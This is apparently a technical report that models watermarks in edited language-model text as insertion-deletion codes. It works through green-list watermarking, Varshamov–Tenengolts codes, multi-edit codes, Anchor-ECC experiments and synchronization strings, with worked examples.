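# Insertion and Deletion Codes as a Model for Watermarks in Edited Language-Model Text

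## How a watermark in text resembles a message sent over a noisy channel

A watermark in language-model text is a signal hidden from readers in the model's choice of words. A program with a secret key can later detect the signal and show that a particular model produced the text, or identify the customer who asked for it. Before then, anyone may edit the text by cutting sentences, adding words or replacing one word with another, and each change can disturb part of the signal.

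Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, has studied this kind of damage for sixty years. An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer, redundant string, so that a receiver can recover the message even if part of the string is damaged. Classical codes deal with symbols that arrive wrong, and insertion-deletion codes also deal with symbols that are lost or added. *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals* (Levenshtein, 1965) opened the subject. *Synchronization Strings and Codes for Insertions and Deletions* (Haeupler and Shahrasbi, 2021) describes a field that lagged far behind the theory of wrong symbols until the second half of the 2010s. Watermark designers have since taken up its methods, treating the watermark as the message and edits to the text as noise on the line.

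### Dividing the vocabulary

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary typically has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model assigns every token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. Usually several tokens would fit, and a watermark uses the choice among them.

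Much later work builds on the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. Before each draw, the program feeds the preceding token to a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and uses the number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. If the hash also takes a secret key, only the key's holder can reproduce the lists. In the simplest version the program never draws a red token. That ruins some sentences: after "Barack" the only sensible token is "Obama", which may well be red. The practical version therefore adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the rest to chance. If the green tokens had total probability m before, they now have

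m·e^δ / (m·e^δ + 1 − m).

Setting δ = 2 raises a green list's share of the probability from 50% to 88%. But if a single red token, such as "Obama", had 99% of the probability, the green share rises only from 1% to about 7%, and the model still usually writes "Obama".

The detector does not require the language model. It recomputes the lists from the text and counts green tokens. With lists of equal size, about half the tokens in text written without the key will be green, so in T tokens the count G should lie near T/2, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The detector computes z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2) and flags the text if z exceeds 4, which happens to unmarked text about three times in 100,000. A text of 200 tokens is flagged if it has more than about 128 green ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of this length with a small open model, OPT-1.3B, at δ = 2,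 and counted 159.5 green tokens on average.

Some designers use the same split of the vocabulary for the whole text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the green list itself can then serve as the secret key. Others use more than two classes. In *RMCW*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a keyed hash to assign each token in the vocabulary to one of q bins. The classes then act as an alphabet. With two classes, a text of 500 tokens becomes a string of 500 bits, and with q classes, it becomes a string of 500 symbols, each between 0 and q − 1. Everything that follows depends on this string and hardly at all on the words themselves.

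### From a mark to a message

The green-list scheme is a zero-bit watermark, which means that a detector can tell only whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark carries a message. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that embeds a user number in every response, so that a phishing email can be traced to the account that requested it. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) argues that zero-bit and multi-bit watermarking are different problems, because finding a mark is a statistical test and reading a message is communication. It attributes the small capacity of earlier multi-bit schemes to designs carried over from the zero-bit case.

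A simple way to make the watermark carry a user number is to let the favoured class change from token to token. The user number is the payload. An encoder turns it into a codeword, a longer string over the alphabet of classes, and at step t the program tilts the model towards the class given by the t-th symbol of the codeword. People then edit the finished text. In communication terms, this editing is the channel, a rule, random or adversarial, for how a sent string may change before someone receives it. The detector maps each token of the edited text back to its class, and a decoder tries to recover the payload from the resulting string. The rate of the code is the payload's length divided by the codeword's, both measured in symbols of the alphabet. A lower rate means more redundancy, but also a longer text for the same user number.

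Qu and colleagues recovered a 20-bit payload without error from 97.6% of their unedited 200-token texts. A zero-bit watermark can also use a codeword. Its detector then only needs to establish that the received string resembles a codeword more closely than expected by chance, which is easier than recovering a payload.

### Losing one's place

Suppose the codeword is 1010101010 and an editor deletes the token carrying the second bit. The detector receives 110101010. If it compares the strings position by position, the first bit agrees, the next eight disagree, and the tenth place is empty, even though nine of the ten bits have survived in the right order. If the editor had instead replaced the second token with one carrying the opposite bit, the detector would have received 1110101010 and found one error.

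The alternating string is the extreme case because all its neighbouring bits differ. After a deletion, the detector compares each later bit with its neighbour, so it finds a mismatch wherever two neighbouring bits of the codeword differ. In a random-looking codeword, that happens in about half the places, the same rate as in text with no watermark. This kind of detector therefore can't distinguish the text after the missing token from unmarked text.

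Coding theorists say a receiver has lost synchronization when it can no longer match the symbols it received to the ones that were sent. A deletion is worse than an erasure, because an erased symbol is unreadable but leaves a visible gap. A deletion in edited prose leaves no gap, and the detector has neither the original text nor the original positions, as Wang and colleagues specify for their own setting. The plain green-list watermark largely avoids this problem because it favours green tokens at every step and derives each list from the preceding token, so a deletion affects only how the detector reads the token just after the cut. Synchronization becomes a problem when the favoured class depends on a position in a codeword.

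Three ways of counting the damage are in use:

- The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ.
- The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.
- The insertion-deletion distance leaves out substitutions, so that replacing a symbol costs two operations, one deletion and one insertion.

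The insertion-deletion distance between strings x and y is |x| + |y| − 2·LCS(x, y). Here |x| is the length of x, and LCS(x, y) is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest string that can be obtained from both x and y by deleting symbols. In the example, the received string contains nine of the original ten bits and no others, so the distance is 10 + 9 − 18 = 1.

| What happens to 1010101010 | Received string | Hamming | Edit | Insertion-deletion |
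|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second bit flips | 1110101010 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The second bit disappears | 110101010 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| The second bit disappears and a 1 joins the end | 1101010101 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row shows what usually happens in a long text, where later tokens move up to fill the gap. Two small operations produce a Hamming distance of nine.

"Edit distance" can mean different things in the two literatures. Haeupler and Shahrasbi define it with insertions and deletions only, and *Reed-Solomon Codes Against Insertions and Deletions* (2025) uses it as a synonym for insertion-deletion distance. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, also include substitutions, as this report does. Distances under the two definitions differ by at most a factor of two, but that matters when a guarantee covers only a few percent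 of the tokens.

### Errors before anyone edits

In the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, about 40 of every 200 tokens were red in the unedited output. A detector that only counts red and green tokens can tolerate this, but for a code, each such token is a wrong symbol. *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models* (Janas, Pieprzyk and Morawiecki, 2026) calls this an embedding error, meaning that the model produced a token of another class despite the tilt.

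The cause is low entropy. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the model's next choice is. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, and a forced choice has none. Realistic text has only about one bit per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025).

The number of errors this causes depends on the scheme. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) requires that no efficient test can distinguish the marked output from the unmarked model's, so the program may not change the model's token probabilities. Instead, it splits the vocabulary at random into two classes and draws two candidate tokens from the model's own distribution. If the candidates fall into different classes, it prints the one in the wanted class. Otherwise it prints either, and the class is right half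 the time. If no token has a probability above one half, the candidates are different tokens at least half the time, and the random split separates two different tokens half the time, so the program can choose the class in at least a quarter of cases. The symbol is therefore right with probability at least 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. In the worst case under this assumption, three symbols in eight are wrong before any editing, and where the model has only one possible token, half are wrong.

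Low entropy also limits how much information a watermark can carry. Gilani and colleagues calculate the capacity, the highest rate at which reliable decoding is possible, for an idealized model that always chooses with equal probability between two tokens picked at random from a very large vocabulary. If the watermark must leave the average next-token probabilities unchanged, the capacity is about 0.28 bits per token. This is less than the one bit of entropy in each choice because the decoder never sees which two tokens the model chose between. At that rate, a 20-bit user number takes at least 72 tokens, even if nobody edits the text.

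Embedding errors are always substitutions, since the model emits exactly one token per step. In real text, they do not fit a binary symmetric channel, in which each bit flips with the same probability regardless of the others. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *CORE-BREW* that under a constant tilt, the chance of hitting the wanted class varies considerably with the prompt and the step. Mazor and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that chooses between the same two tokens throughout a passage, under one fixed split. If the split separates the two tokens, every symbol is correct; otherwise, the passage carries no information. Some proofs nonetheless assume independent embedding errors. Mazor and colleagues need this assumption for one of their own results, but call it unrealistic.

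### Random editors and hostile ones

The editor's changes add to the embedding errors, and theorists model these changes as either independent random edits or worst-case edits. Independent random edits affect each position with the same fixed probability, so at a deletion rate of 5%, a text of 200 tokens loses about ten, scattered throughout. Worst-case edits are limited only in number. An adversary allowed ten deletions may study the text first and take all ten from the passage that carries most of the signal. A code that withstands every pattern of ten edits also withstands random edits, as long as there are no more than ten. But a code proven to withstand random edits may fail when an editor rewrites one paragraph heavily and leaves the rest alone.

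The adversary's knowledge matters as much as the number of edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, of which someone changes 200. If that person knows the rule behind the lists, each change can turn both the new token and the next one red, because the next token's list depends on the new one. At most 400 tokens turn red, and z is still about 6.3. Without that knowledge, each affected token has an even chance of staying green, so the expected damage halves and z is about 19. A leaked key does more harm to codes with more delicate structure. Christ and colleagues warn that for earlier code-based watermarks, an attacker with the detection key can easily find much smaller changes that remove the watermark. They therefore aim for the strongest form of robustness, against an adversary with the key and unlimited computing power. Such robustness would let the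 provider publish the detection key so that anyone could check a text.

No watermark can withstand every editor, since a capable one can discard the text and write another. Each proof therefore has to limit the edits. Golowich and Moitra argue for a limit proportional to the length of the text, because replacing 5% of the words with synonyms takes little effort and an honest editor improving the prose also makes changes at a steady rate. They consider "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as a student with an essay due, and not someone with the means to train an unmarked model.

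Each of these proofs therefore guarantees that decoding succeeds, at least with high probability, if the edits stay within a stated class. For 20 bits in 200 tokens, Qu and colleagues prove that their decoder tolerates an edit distance of 17 on average, or 8.5% of the tokens. Correcting typing errors would normally stay within that limit. Exchanging two neighbouring clauses of twelve tokens each, with no token occurring twice, takes 24 edits, so the theorem no longer applies. The watermark may still be nearly intact, because their scheme, like the green list, ties each reading to the preceding token, and most tokens still have the same predecessor. Paraphrasing changes the words as well as their order, so it is more likely to exceed the limit and does more damage to the watermark. For each of the codes and watermarks that follow, we therefore need to know whether rewriting stays within the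 class of edits that its proof covers and, if not, how much the detector can still read.

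## Levenshtein's theorem and the Varshamov–Tenengolts code: correcting one lost symbol

The strictest limit on an editor in a proof is a single edit. Coding theorists nearly settled that case in 1965 with a checksum simple enough to compute by hand. Levenshtein considered sets of binary strings of the same length n. Such a set is a code that corrects s deletions if no received string can result from two different codewords through s or fewer deletions each. The receiver can then always, in principle, identify the codeword the sender chose.

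### Why it is enough to check deletions

Levenshtein proved that a code that corrects s deletions also corrects any mixture of insertions and deletions that totals at most s. So although editors add words as well as removing them, a designer only has to check that the code corrects s deletions.

The proof uses only longest common subsequences. If two different codewords x and y of length n share a subsequence of length n − s, an editor can reduce both to it by deleting s symbols from each, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. A code therefore corrects s deletions exactly when LCS(x, y) is less than n − s for every pair of distinct codewords.

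Now suppose the code fails against mixtures of insertions and deletions, so that two codewords x and y can both become the same string z. Say x becomes z through i deletions and j insertions, and y through i′ deletions and j′ insertions, where i + j ≤ s and i′ + j′ ≤ s. All but j symbols of z come from x and all but j′ come from y, so at least |z| − j − j′ come from both. In order, these symbols form a common subsequence of x and y. Since |z| = n − i + j = n − i′ + j′, the bound |z| − j − j′ equals both n − i − j′ and n − i′ − j. It therefore equals their average, n − (i + j + i′ + j′)/2, which is at least n − s. So x and y share a subsequence of length at least n − s, and the code cannot correct s deletions.

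A code corrects s insertions and deletions exactly when the insertion-deletion distance between any two codewords is greater than 2s. If codewords differ in length, a code may correct deletions alone and insertions alone but fail when either can occur. For example, the set {1, 111} corrects one deletion or one insertion if the type of error is known, but not if it is unknown, because the string 11 can come from 1 by an insertion or from 111 by a deletion.

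Each substitution counts as two operations. Xie and Chen (2026) state in *Explicit Edit Codes via Multicoloring* that a code correcting 2t deletions corrects any t edits. This rule does not guarantee that a code correcting a single deletion can also correct a single substitution.

### A checksum that depends on position

Varshamov and Tenengol'ts designed their code in *Code Correcting Single Asymmetric Errors* (1965) for lines on which a 1 may turn into a 0 but never the reverse. Levenshtein noticed that it also corrects the deletion of a single bit.

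Choose a number a between 0 and n. The Varshamov–Tenengolts code VT_a(n) consists of all binary strings x₁x₂…xₙ for which

1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃ + … + n·xₙ ≡ a (mod n + 1),

which means that the sum leaves the remainder a when divided by n + 1. In other words, add up the positions of the ones and look at the remainder. An ordinary parity check only counts the ones, so it would reveal that a 1 had vanished but not where. Here each 1 contributes its position, and a deletion changes the position of everything behind it.

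For n = 6 and a = 0, the sum must be divisible by 7. Ten of the 64 strings qualify: 000000, 100001, 010010, 001100, 110100, 001011, 011110, 101101, 110011 and 111111. In 110100, for example, the ones are at positions 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7.

Every string of length n belongs to exactly one of the n + 1 classes, so the largest class has at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) members. According to Sloane's survey *On Single-Deletion-Correcting Codes*, a = 0 always gives a class of the largest size. The redundancy, the number of bits used for protection, is then at most log₂(n + 1), which is less than eight bits for a 200-bit codeword. Short codewords use a larger share of their bits for protection. For example, VT₀(10) has 94 members, enough for six whole bits of payload in ten symbols.

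For large n, no code that corrects one deletion can be much larger than the Varshamov–Tenengolts code. A run is a maximal stretch of equal bits. Deleting any bit of a run gives the same string, so a codeword with r runs can become r different strings by losing one bit. Most strings of length n have about n/2 runs. Two codewords can't shorten to the same string, and only 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings of length n − 1 exist, so for large n no code can have many more than 2ⁿ⁻¹/(n/2) = 2ⁿ/n codewords.

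VT₀(n) is conjectured to be the largest possible code at every length. Sloane reports that computer searches found nothing larger up to length 8, but does not find the general conjecture especially compelling. In VT₀(6), 110100 and 001011 can be replaced with 111000 and 000111, and the code still corrects any one lost bit. Losing a bit from the new pair can produce only four different strings, compared with eight for the old pair. At some greater length, a similar replacement might free enough strings for an extra codeword.

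Sloane also reports Levenshtein's later result that these codes are perfect, meaning that every string of n − 1 bits can be obtained from exactly one codeword by a deletion. This has a drawback for watermarking, because the decoder returns a codeword for any n − 1 bits, including bits from text that was never marked.

### Putting the lost bit back

Suppose the receiver knows n and a, and gets n − 1 bits, w of which are ones. The decoder adds up the positions of these ones, subtracts the total from a, and takes the remainder modulo n + 1. The result, D, is the amount by which the checksum has dropped.

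If the lost bit was a 0, the only change is that every 1 to its right has moved one place to the left, so D equals the number of ones to the right of the gap. That is at most w. If the lost bit was a 1 at position p, the checksum drops by p as well as by the number of ones to the right. Position p is one more than the number of zeros and ones to the left of the gap, so D comes to 1 + w + (zeros to the left), which is more than w and at most n. The two ranges never overlap, and the decoder can follow a simple rule:

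- If D ≤ w, insert a 0 with exactly D ones to its right.
- If D > w, insert a 1 with exactly D − w − 1 zeros to its left.

The codeword 110100 belongs to VT₀(6). If its third bit is deleted, the decoder receives 11100. This word has w = 3 ones, and their positions sum to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so D = −6 mod 7 = 1. Since D ≤ w, the decoder inserts a 0 with one 1 to its right and recovers 110100.

If the same codeword loses its second bit, it arrives as 10100. Then w = 2, the positions of the 1s add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and D = 3. Since 3 > 2, a 1 is missing, with 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 zeros to its left. Inserting it at the front restores 110100. The decoder cannot determine whether the first or the second bit was lost, because both losses produce 10100, but the repaired string is the same either way.

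By Levenshtein's theorem, the same code also corrects one inserted bit. If 1101100 arrives, the receiver removes one bit from each of the string's four runs in turn, which gives 101100, 111100, 110100 and 110110. Their position sums are 8, 10, 7 and 12. Only the third is divisible by 7, so the receiver decodes the string as 110100.

The code cannot always correct two deletions. Deleting the second and fourth bits of 110100 leaves 1000, and so does deleting the last bit and one of the zeros of 100001. Both six-bit strings are codewords of VT₀(6), so no decoder that receives 1000 can determine which one the sender used.

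### Substitutions and larger alphabets

VT₀(6) cannot correct a substitution either. It contains 000000 and 100001, and changing a single bit turns either of them into 100000. Levenshtein solved this by enlarging the modulus from n + 1 to 2n. Changing bit j moves the checksum up or down by j, and with a modulus of 2n the shorter distance between the received checksum and the correct one is always j, so the decoder flips bit j. The code can still correct a deletion or an insertion.

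For n = 6 the modulus is 12, and 110100 belongs to the class a = 7. If its fifth bit flips, the received word 110110 has a sum of 12, which is five too high, so bit 5 is wrong. If its second bit flips instead, 100100 has a sum of 5, which is two too low, so bit 2 is wrong. The larger modulus adds close to one bit of redundancy, since the best class now has at least 2ⁿ/(2n) members. For n = 10, that is at least 52 codewords, enough to encode five whole bits.

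Swapping two neighbouring words is one of the most common edits, but the code is not guaranteed to correct it. Swapping the second and third bits of 110100 gives 101100, whose sum is 8. This is one too high, so the decoder flips bit 1 and returns 001100. That is the wrong codeword, but it belongs to the same class, so the decoder cannot detect the mistake.

A watermark with more than two token classes needs a code over a larger alphabet, and Tenengolts constructed one in 1984. *On Naisargik Images of Varshamov-Tenengolts and Helberg Codes* (2024) gives the definition. Each string of n symbols between 0 and q − 1 has a helper string of bits, with a 1 wherever a symbol is no larger than the next one and a 0 wherever it is larger. The string is a codeword if its helper string satisfies the Varshamov–Tenengolts condition with remainder a modulo n and its symbols add up to b modulo q, where a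 and b are fixed. The best choice of a and b gives at least qⁿ/(qn) codewords.

The symbol sum determines the value of the lost symbol, and the helper string determines where it belongs. Take the string 201312 over the symbols 0 to 3. Its helper string is 01101, with a position sum of 10, so a = 4 modulo 6, and its symbols add up to 9, so b = 1 modulo 4. If the third symbol is lost, 20312 arrives. Its symbols add up to 8, which is 0 modulo 4, so the missing symbol must be a 1. The helper string is now 0101, and the binary decoder restores it to 01101. Inserting a 1 into 20312 produces this helper string only if the 1 goes between the 0 and the 3.

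### One edit in a text of 200 tokens

Suppose a provider turns the classes of a 200-token text into one long codeword, using the version that corrects any single edit. An editor then changes each token independently with probability 5%. The probability of at most one edit is

0.95²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0004,

or 0.04%. The guarantee is exact, and for a text of this length it almost never applies.

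Shorter codewords fail much less often. A block of ten tokens has at most one edit with probability 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 91%. Of the twenty blocks in the text, fewer than two would fail on average, and a second code running across the blocks could correct those failures. At five bits per block, the text would carry 100 bits, including the second code's redundancy, so a 20-bit user number would fit easily.

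This calculation assumes that the detector knows where each block begins. Otherwise a single deletion shifts every later block, and their bits get the wrong weights. In 1965 Levenshtein observed that if a block can have two or more insertions, no code lets the receiver find the end of the first block in every possible received stream. He proposed putting a fixed separator word between codewords, chosen so that the code could handle the remaining errors in locating the boundaries. Some watermarks now use tokens as similar markers.

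The calculation also leaves out embedding errors. If each bit of a codeword is correct with probability 80%, about the share of green tokens in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and the errors are independent, all ten bits of a block are correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Another 27% of blocks contain exactly one wrong bit. The version of the code with modulus 2n can correct that bit, but not an edit in the same block as well. When both embedding errors and edits are counted, about a quarter of the blocks have at most one error in total and are therefore guaranteed to be correctable.

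The code has too little redundancy for such a noisy channel, so no change to the checksum would fix this. When one bit in five flips at random, Shannon's noisy-channel theorem limits reliable communication to about 28 bits per 100 symbols, even if nobody edits the text. Ten-symbol blocks with five or six bits of payload exceed that limit by a factor of about two. A workable design would need an inner layer that first reduces embedding errors, for instance by using several tokens for each bit, but each additional token is another place where an edit can occur.

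Heavier rewriting makes correction even less reliable. If each token has a 30% chance of changing independently, a ten-token block stays within one edit only 15% of the time, even with perfect embedding and known boundaries. Paraphrasing changes some sentences more than others, so blocks in untouched sentences may survive intact while those in rewritten sentences decode incorrectly.

### Codes for two or more edits

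Correcting several edits per codeword turned out to be far harder than correcting one. For any fixed number t of deletions and a large length n, a counting argument like the one above shows that every code needs at least about t·log₂ n bits of redundancy. A greedy argument shows that 2t·log₂ n bits suffice. Each string can be confused with on the order of n²ᵗ others, so one can pick a string, discard those others, pick another, and continue. But this procedure has to search through exponentially many strings and gives no practical way to encode a message.

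Efficient constructions took half a century. *Seed Recycling* (Quan D. and Vu, 2026) dates the first explicit codes with redundancy proportional to log n to 2016, in work by Brakensiek, Guruswami and Zbarsky. For two deletions, *Codes Correcting Two Deletions* (2017) achieved about 8·log₂ n bits, against a lower bound of about 2·log₂ n. *Explicit two-deletion codes with redundancy matching the existential bound* (Guruswami and Håstad, 2020) halved that to about 4·log₂ n by adding check equations to the Varshamov–Tenengolts code. It also gave a code with about 3·log₂ n bits of redundancy whose decoder narrows the answer to two candidates, which might be enough for tracing a text to a customer.

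Until the autumn of 2026, the best explicit codes for correcting t edits, for t ≥ 3, needed about 4t·log₂ n bits, twice as many as the greedy argument gives. That autumn, Quan D. and Vu removed the factor of two for binary codes, apart from smaller terms. *Making Every Edit Count* (2026) reduced the smaller terms to a constant, and Xie and Chen reached the same leading term for every fixed alphabet.

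Xie and Chen's method treats each possible message as a point in a network and connects two points if t edits to each could make them identical. Every point gets a colour that differs from those of the points connected to it, and the encoder appends this colour to the message in a short, well-protected form. After the edits, the decoder lists all strings that could have been sent and keeps the only one whose colour fits. The appended colour takes up about 4t·log₂ n bits in a binary code. Xie and Chen let each message have many permitted colours, so that the choice among them can carry about 2t·log₂ n bits of payload, which offsets half of the added bits.

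En Gad (2026), in *Polynomially larger deletion codes by linear hashing of substring counts*, proved that better codes exist, with a redundancy of about (2t − 1)·log₂ n for t ≥ 2. For two deletions, the coefficient falls from 4 to 3. This was the first improvement in the leading coefficient since 1965, but the proof shows only that the codes exist and gives no efficient encoder. En Gad also recalls that the standard tools of coding theory help little here, because most codes for substitutions are linear (the sum of two codewords is again a codeword), and a linear code that corrects even one deletion must use at least half its length for redundancy.

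Correcting deletions takes fewer extra symbols when the alphabet is large. *Systematic Codes Correcting Two Deletions with Three Redundant Symbols over Large Alphabets* (2026) corrects two deletions with three extra symbols and proves that two would not be enough for messages of two or more symbols. A watermark can't easily take advantage of this, because the more classes the vocabulary is divided into, the less often a model with about one bit of entropy per word can produce a token from the required class.

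One obstacle to applying these results to edited prose is computing time. For t edits in n symbols, Xie and Chen's encoder takes on the order of n⁶ᵗ⁺² steps, which is about 10³² for two edits in 200 symbols. The encoder is polynomial-time in the sense that describes how the step count grows, but it is too slow to use in practice.

The other obstacle is the number of edits. Correcting ten edits in a 200-bit codeword would require about 2 × 10 × log₂ 200, or 153, redundant bits. Correcting fifteen, enough to cover roughly 95% of texts at an edit rate of 5%, would require 229, more than the codeword contains. These leading terms are only a rough guide at such short lengths, but splitting the text into moderately longer blocks doesn't seem to help. A block of twenty tokens has at most two edits 92% of the time, about as often as a block of ten has at most one. Protecting the block of twenty against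 two edits would take about 17 of its 20 bits, while protecting two separate blocks of ten against one edit each would take fewer than nine bits in total. When the number of edits grows in proportion to the text, we need a different kind of code, which synchronization strings provide.

### Watermarks that use the checksum

At least two published text watermarks, both from the same seven researchers, contain a Varshamov–Tenengolts code. Both use it to locate edits in a text, not to recover a user number. *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) addresses an editor who changes one claim in a watermarked answer. The rest of the mark remains intact, so the altered claim still appears to come from the model.

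Anchor-ECC divides the vocabulary into a class for 0, a class for 1 and 150 common words that serve as anchors. Each block consists of seven bits and one anchor. The seven bits must satisfy both a Varshamov–Tenengolts condition and the parity conditions of a Hamming code, which corrects single substitutions. Ten strings satisfy both. While the model writes, the program keeps track of which of the ten are still possible. If either bit could lead to a valid string, the program leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If only one could, it raises the scores of the words in that class by a constant δ, as in the green-list scheme. The model's probabilities thus determine which codeword appears, so the block carries no message.

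The detector uses both the anchors and the contents of the blocks to find the boundaries. It searches for the division of the whole text into blocks with the lowest total penalty, where each edit needed to reach a valid string adds one point, and so does each missing or altered anchor. It then flags the blocks that don't fit.

Experiments by Deng and colleagues show how much embedding errors matter. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, to generate answers to 256 questions, with 18 blocks per answer. At δ = 2, an average of only 1.8 of the 18 blocks were valid before editing, or 10%, compared with the 8% of random seven-bit strings that would pass both tests by chance. The detector, which had to tolerate small deviations at this setting, flagged 26% of the edited blocks and 8% of the unedited ones. At δ = 20, which almost rules out the wrong class, an average of 16.7 blocks were valid, and the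 detector flagged 99.7% of the edited blocks and 7.5% of the unedited ones.

The stronger tilt damages the prose. Deng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the unmarked model. It was 1.96 for ordinary answers, but already 23 at δ = 2 and 67 at δ = 20. Reserving an eighth of the vocabulary for anchors, instead of 150 words, reduced perplexity at δ = 20 to 30, but it also made an inserted word more likely to look like a block boundary.

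The group's earlier watermark, which Deng and colleagues call Sync-VT, combines Varshamov–Tenengolts blocks with a synchronization string and has no Hamming code. In the same comparison at δ = 20, it flagged 96% of blocks with insertions and 95% with deletions, but only 33% with substitutions, which it was not designed to detect.

Deng and colleagues also had a language model edit 72 of the Anchor-ECC answers, for purposes that ranged from polishing the grammar to inventing a source. At δ = 20 the detector flagged 92% of the edited blocks. It missed only blocks in which every change left the string of classes unchanged, for example because a new word belonged to the same class as the old one. The edits were light, affecting about five blocks in 18. A full paraphrase would probably cause the detector to flag almost every block, which would show that someone rewrote the text but not what it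 said before. Anchor-ECC's separate whole-text score distinguished marked answers from unmarked ones almost perfectly, even at δ = 2, but Deng and colleagues report that result for unedited answers.

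## Synchronization strings: correcting a fixed fraction of worst-case edits

A code that corrects a fixed number of edits needs a smaller share of its codeword for redundancy as the codeword grows. For s deletions in a codeword of n bits, 2s·log₂ n redundant bits suffice, and Alon, Bourla and colleagues (2022) proved in *Logarithmically larger deletion codes of all distances* that there are codes that need about log₂ log₂ n fewer. But if an editor changes 5% of the text, s grows with n, and the same formula gives 0.1·n·log₂ n bits, which is more than the whole codeword once n exceeds 1,024.

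The formula overstates the redundancy needed because it assumes that s is tiny compared with n. Recording which 5% of n symbols were deleted takes only about 0.29·n bits, but the redundancy still has to grow in proportion to the text's length. Theorists therefore ask whether a code has positive rate, meaning that the payload stays above some fixed positive share of the codeword, however long the codeword is.

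The older way to track position in a codeword is to put markers, or separator words, between blocks, but a worst-case editor can attack the markers themselves. If a codeword of 1,000 symbols has a marker after every ten, an editor with 50 deletions can damage half of the boundaries, and a second code has to repair the blocks on either side. In 1999, Schulman and Zuckerman built the first efficient codes with positive rate against a constant fraction of edits. According to *Deletion codes in the high-noise and high-rate regimes* (2014), these binary codes correct a small constant fraction of worst-case insertions and deletions, as well as a small fraction of transpositions. Their rate stays well below 1 even when edits are rare.

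### Numbering the symbols

Another remedy is to send every symbol together with its position. A deletion then leaves a gap in the numbering, so the receiver can treat the missing symbol as an erasure. An insertion makes a number occur twice, and the receiver treats that position as unreadable. If an editor uses two edits to delete a symbol and insert a different one with the same number, the receiver gets one wrong symbol.

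An ordinary code in which any two codewords differ in at least d positions can correct e erasures and w wrong symbols whenever e + 2w < d. Coding theorists therefore count an erasure as one half-error and a wrong symbol as two. If the symbols are numbered, k insertions and deletions cause at most k half-errors, and any good code for substitutions can then be used to correct them.

Each position number takes about ten bits in a codeword of 1,000 symbols, and more in longer codewords. If each message symbol carries a fixed number of bits, the rate falls towards zero as codewords get longer.

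In *Synchronization Strings*, Haeupler and Shahrasbi (2017) replaced the numbers with symbols from an alphabet whose size does not depend on n. The sender and the receiver agree on an index string in advance, and the sender attaches its i-th symbol to the i-th message symbol. Index symbols repeat, so the receiver has to work out positions from their order.

A sender pairs each bit of the message 101100 with a symbol of the index string abcadb. An editor deletes the second pair, (0, b), and inserts a new pair, (0, c), after the d. The receiver gets the index symbols a, c, a, d, c, b. Their longest common subsequence with abcadb is acadb, which places five of the six symbols at positions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The leftover c fits only position 3, which already has a c, so the receiver marks that position as unreadable. Position 2 is empty. The receiver passes 1??100 to the ordinary code, which now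 has to correct two erasures instead of two edits.

This index string is a poor one. If the editor deletes the first three pairs instead, the receiver gets a, d, b and can't tell whether the a came from position 1 or position 4. A good index string must resemble itself as little as possible when it is shifted or some of its symbols are deleted.

### The self-matching property

In their later survey, Haeupler and Shahrasbi define the requirement by comparing a string of length n with a copy of itself. Lines may be drawn between equal symbols in the two copies, provided no two lines cross or share an end. A line is bad if it joins two different positions. The string is ε-self-matching if no such drawing contains εn or more bad lines. In abcadb, lines can join the first a to the second a and the first b to the second b, giving two bad lines for six symbols.

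The decoder finds a longest common subsequence of the index string and the received index symbols, and gives each matched symbol the position of its partner. It then removes the matched symbols from the received string and repeats the procedure with the rest, for 1/√ε rounds in all. Symbols that survived the editing can go astray in two ways:

- **Wrong position.** If a symbol sent at position i lands at position j, the index string has the same symbol at i and j. All such mistakes in one round together form a set of bad lines, so there are fewer than εn of them. Over 1/√ε rounds, that makes at most √ε·n.
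- **No position.** Suppose u surviving symbols are still unmatched at the end. They were available in every round and form a common subsequence with the index string, so every round must have matched at least u symbols. The received string has at most 2n symbols, hence u/√ε ≤ 2n and u ≤ 2√ε·n.

More rounds would leave fewer symbols unmatched but allow more mistakes, and 1/√ε rounds balance the two. With this choice, k insertions and deletions leave at most k + 3√ε·n symbols wrong or missing, where the k term comes directly from the edits.

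For n = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. The decoder runs 100 rounds, and at most 30 surviving symbols are not assigned their correct positions. Adding the 50 edits gives a total of 80. Haeupler and Shahrasbi showed in their original paper that each such symbol adds at most two half-errors, so an ordinary code that corrects 50 + 2 × 30 = 110 half-errors can recover the message.

An ε this small requires a large alphabet, though. The index string must have fewer than εn = 0.1 bad lines, which means it can have none. A repeated symbol would create a bad line, so all 1,000 index symbols must differ, and the scheme amounts to numbering the positions. No surviving symbol is then misplaced, so the true total is 50, and the bound overstates it by 30.

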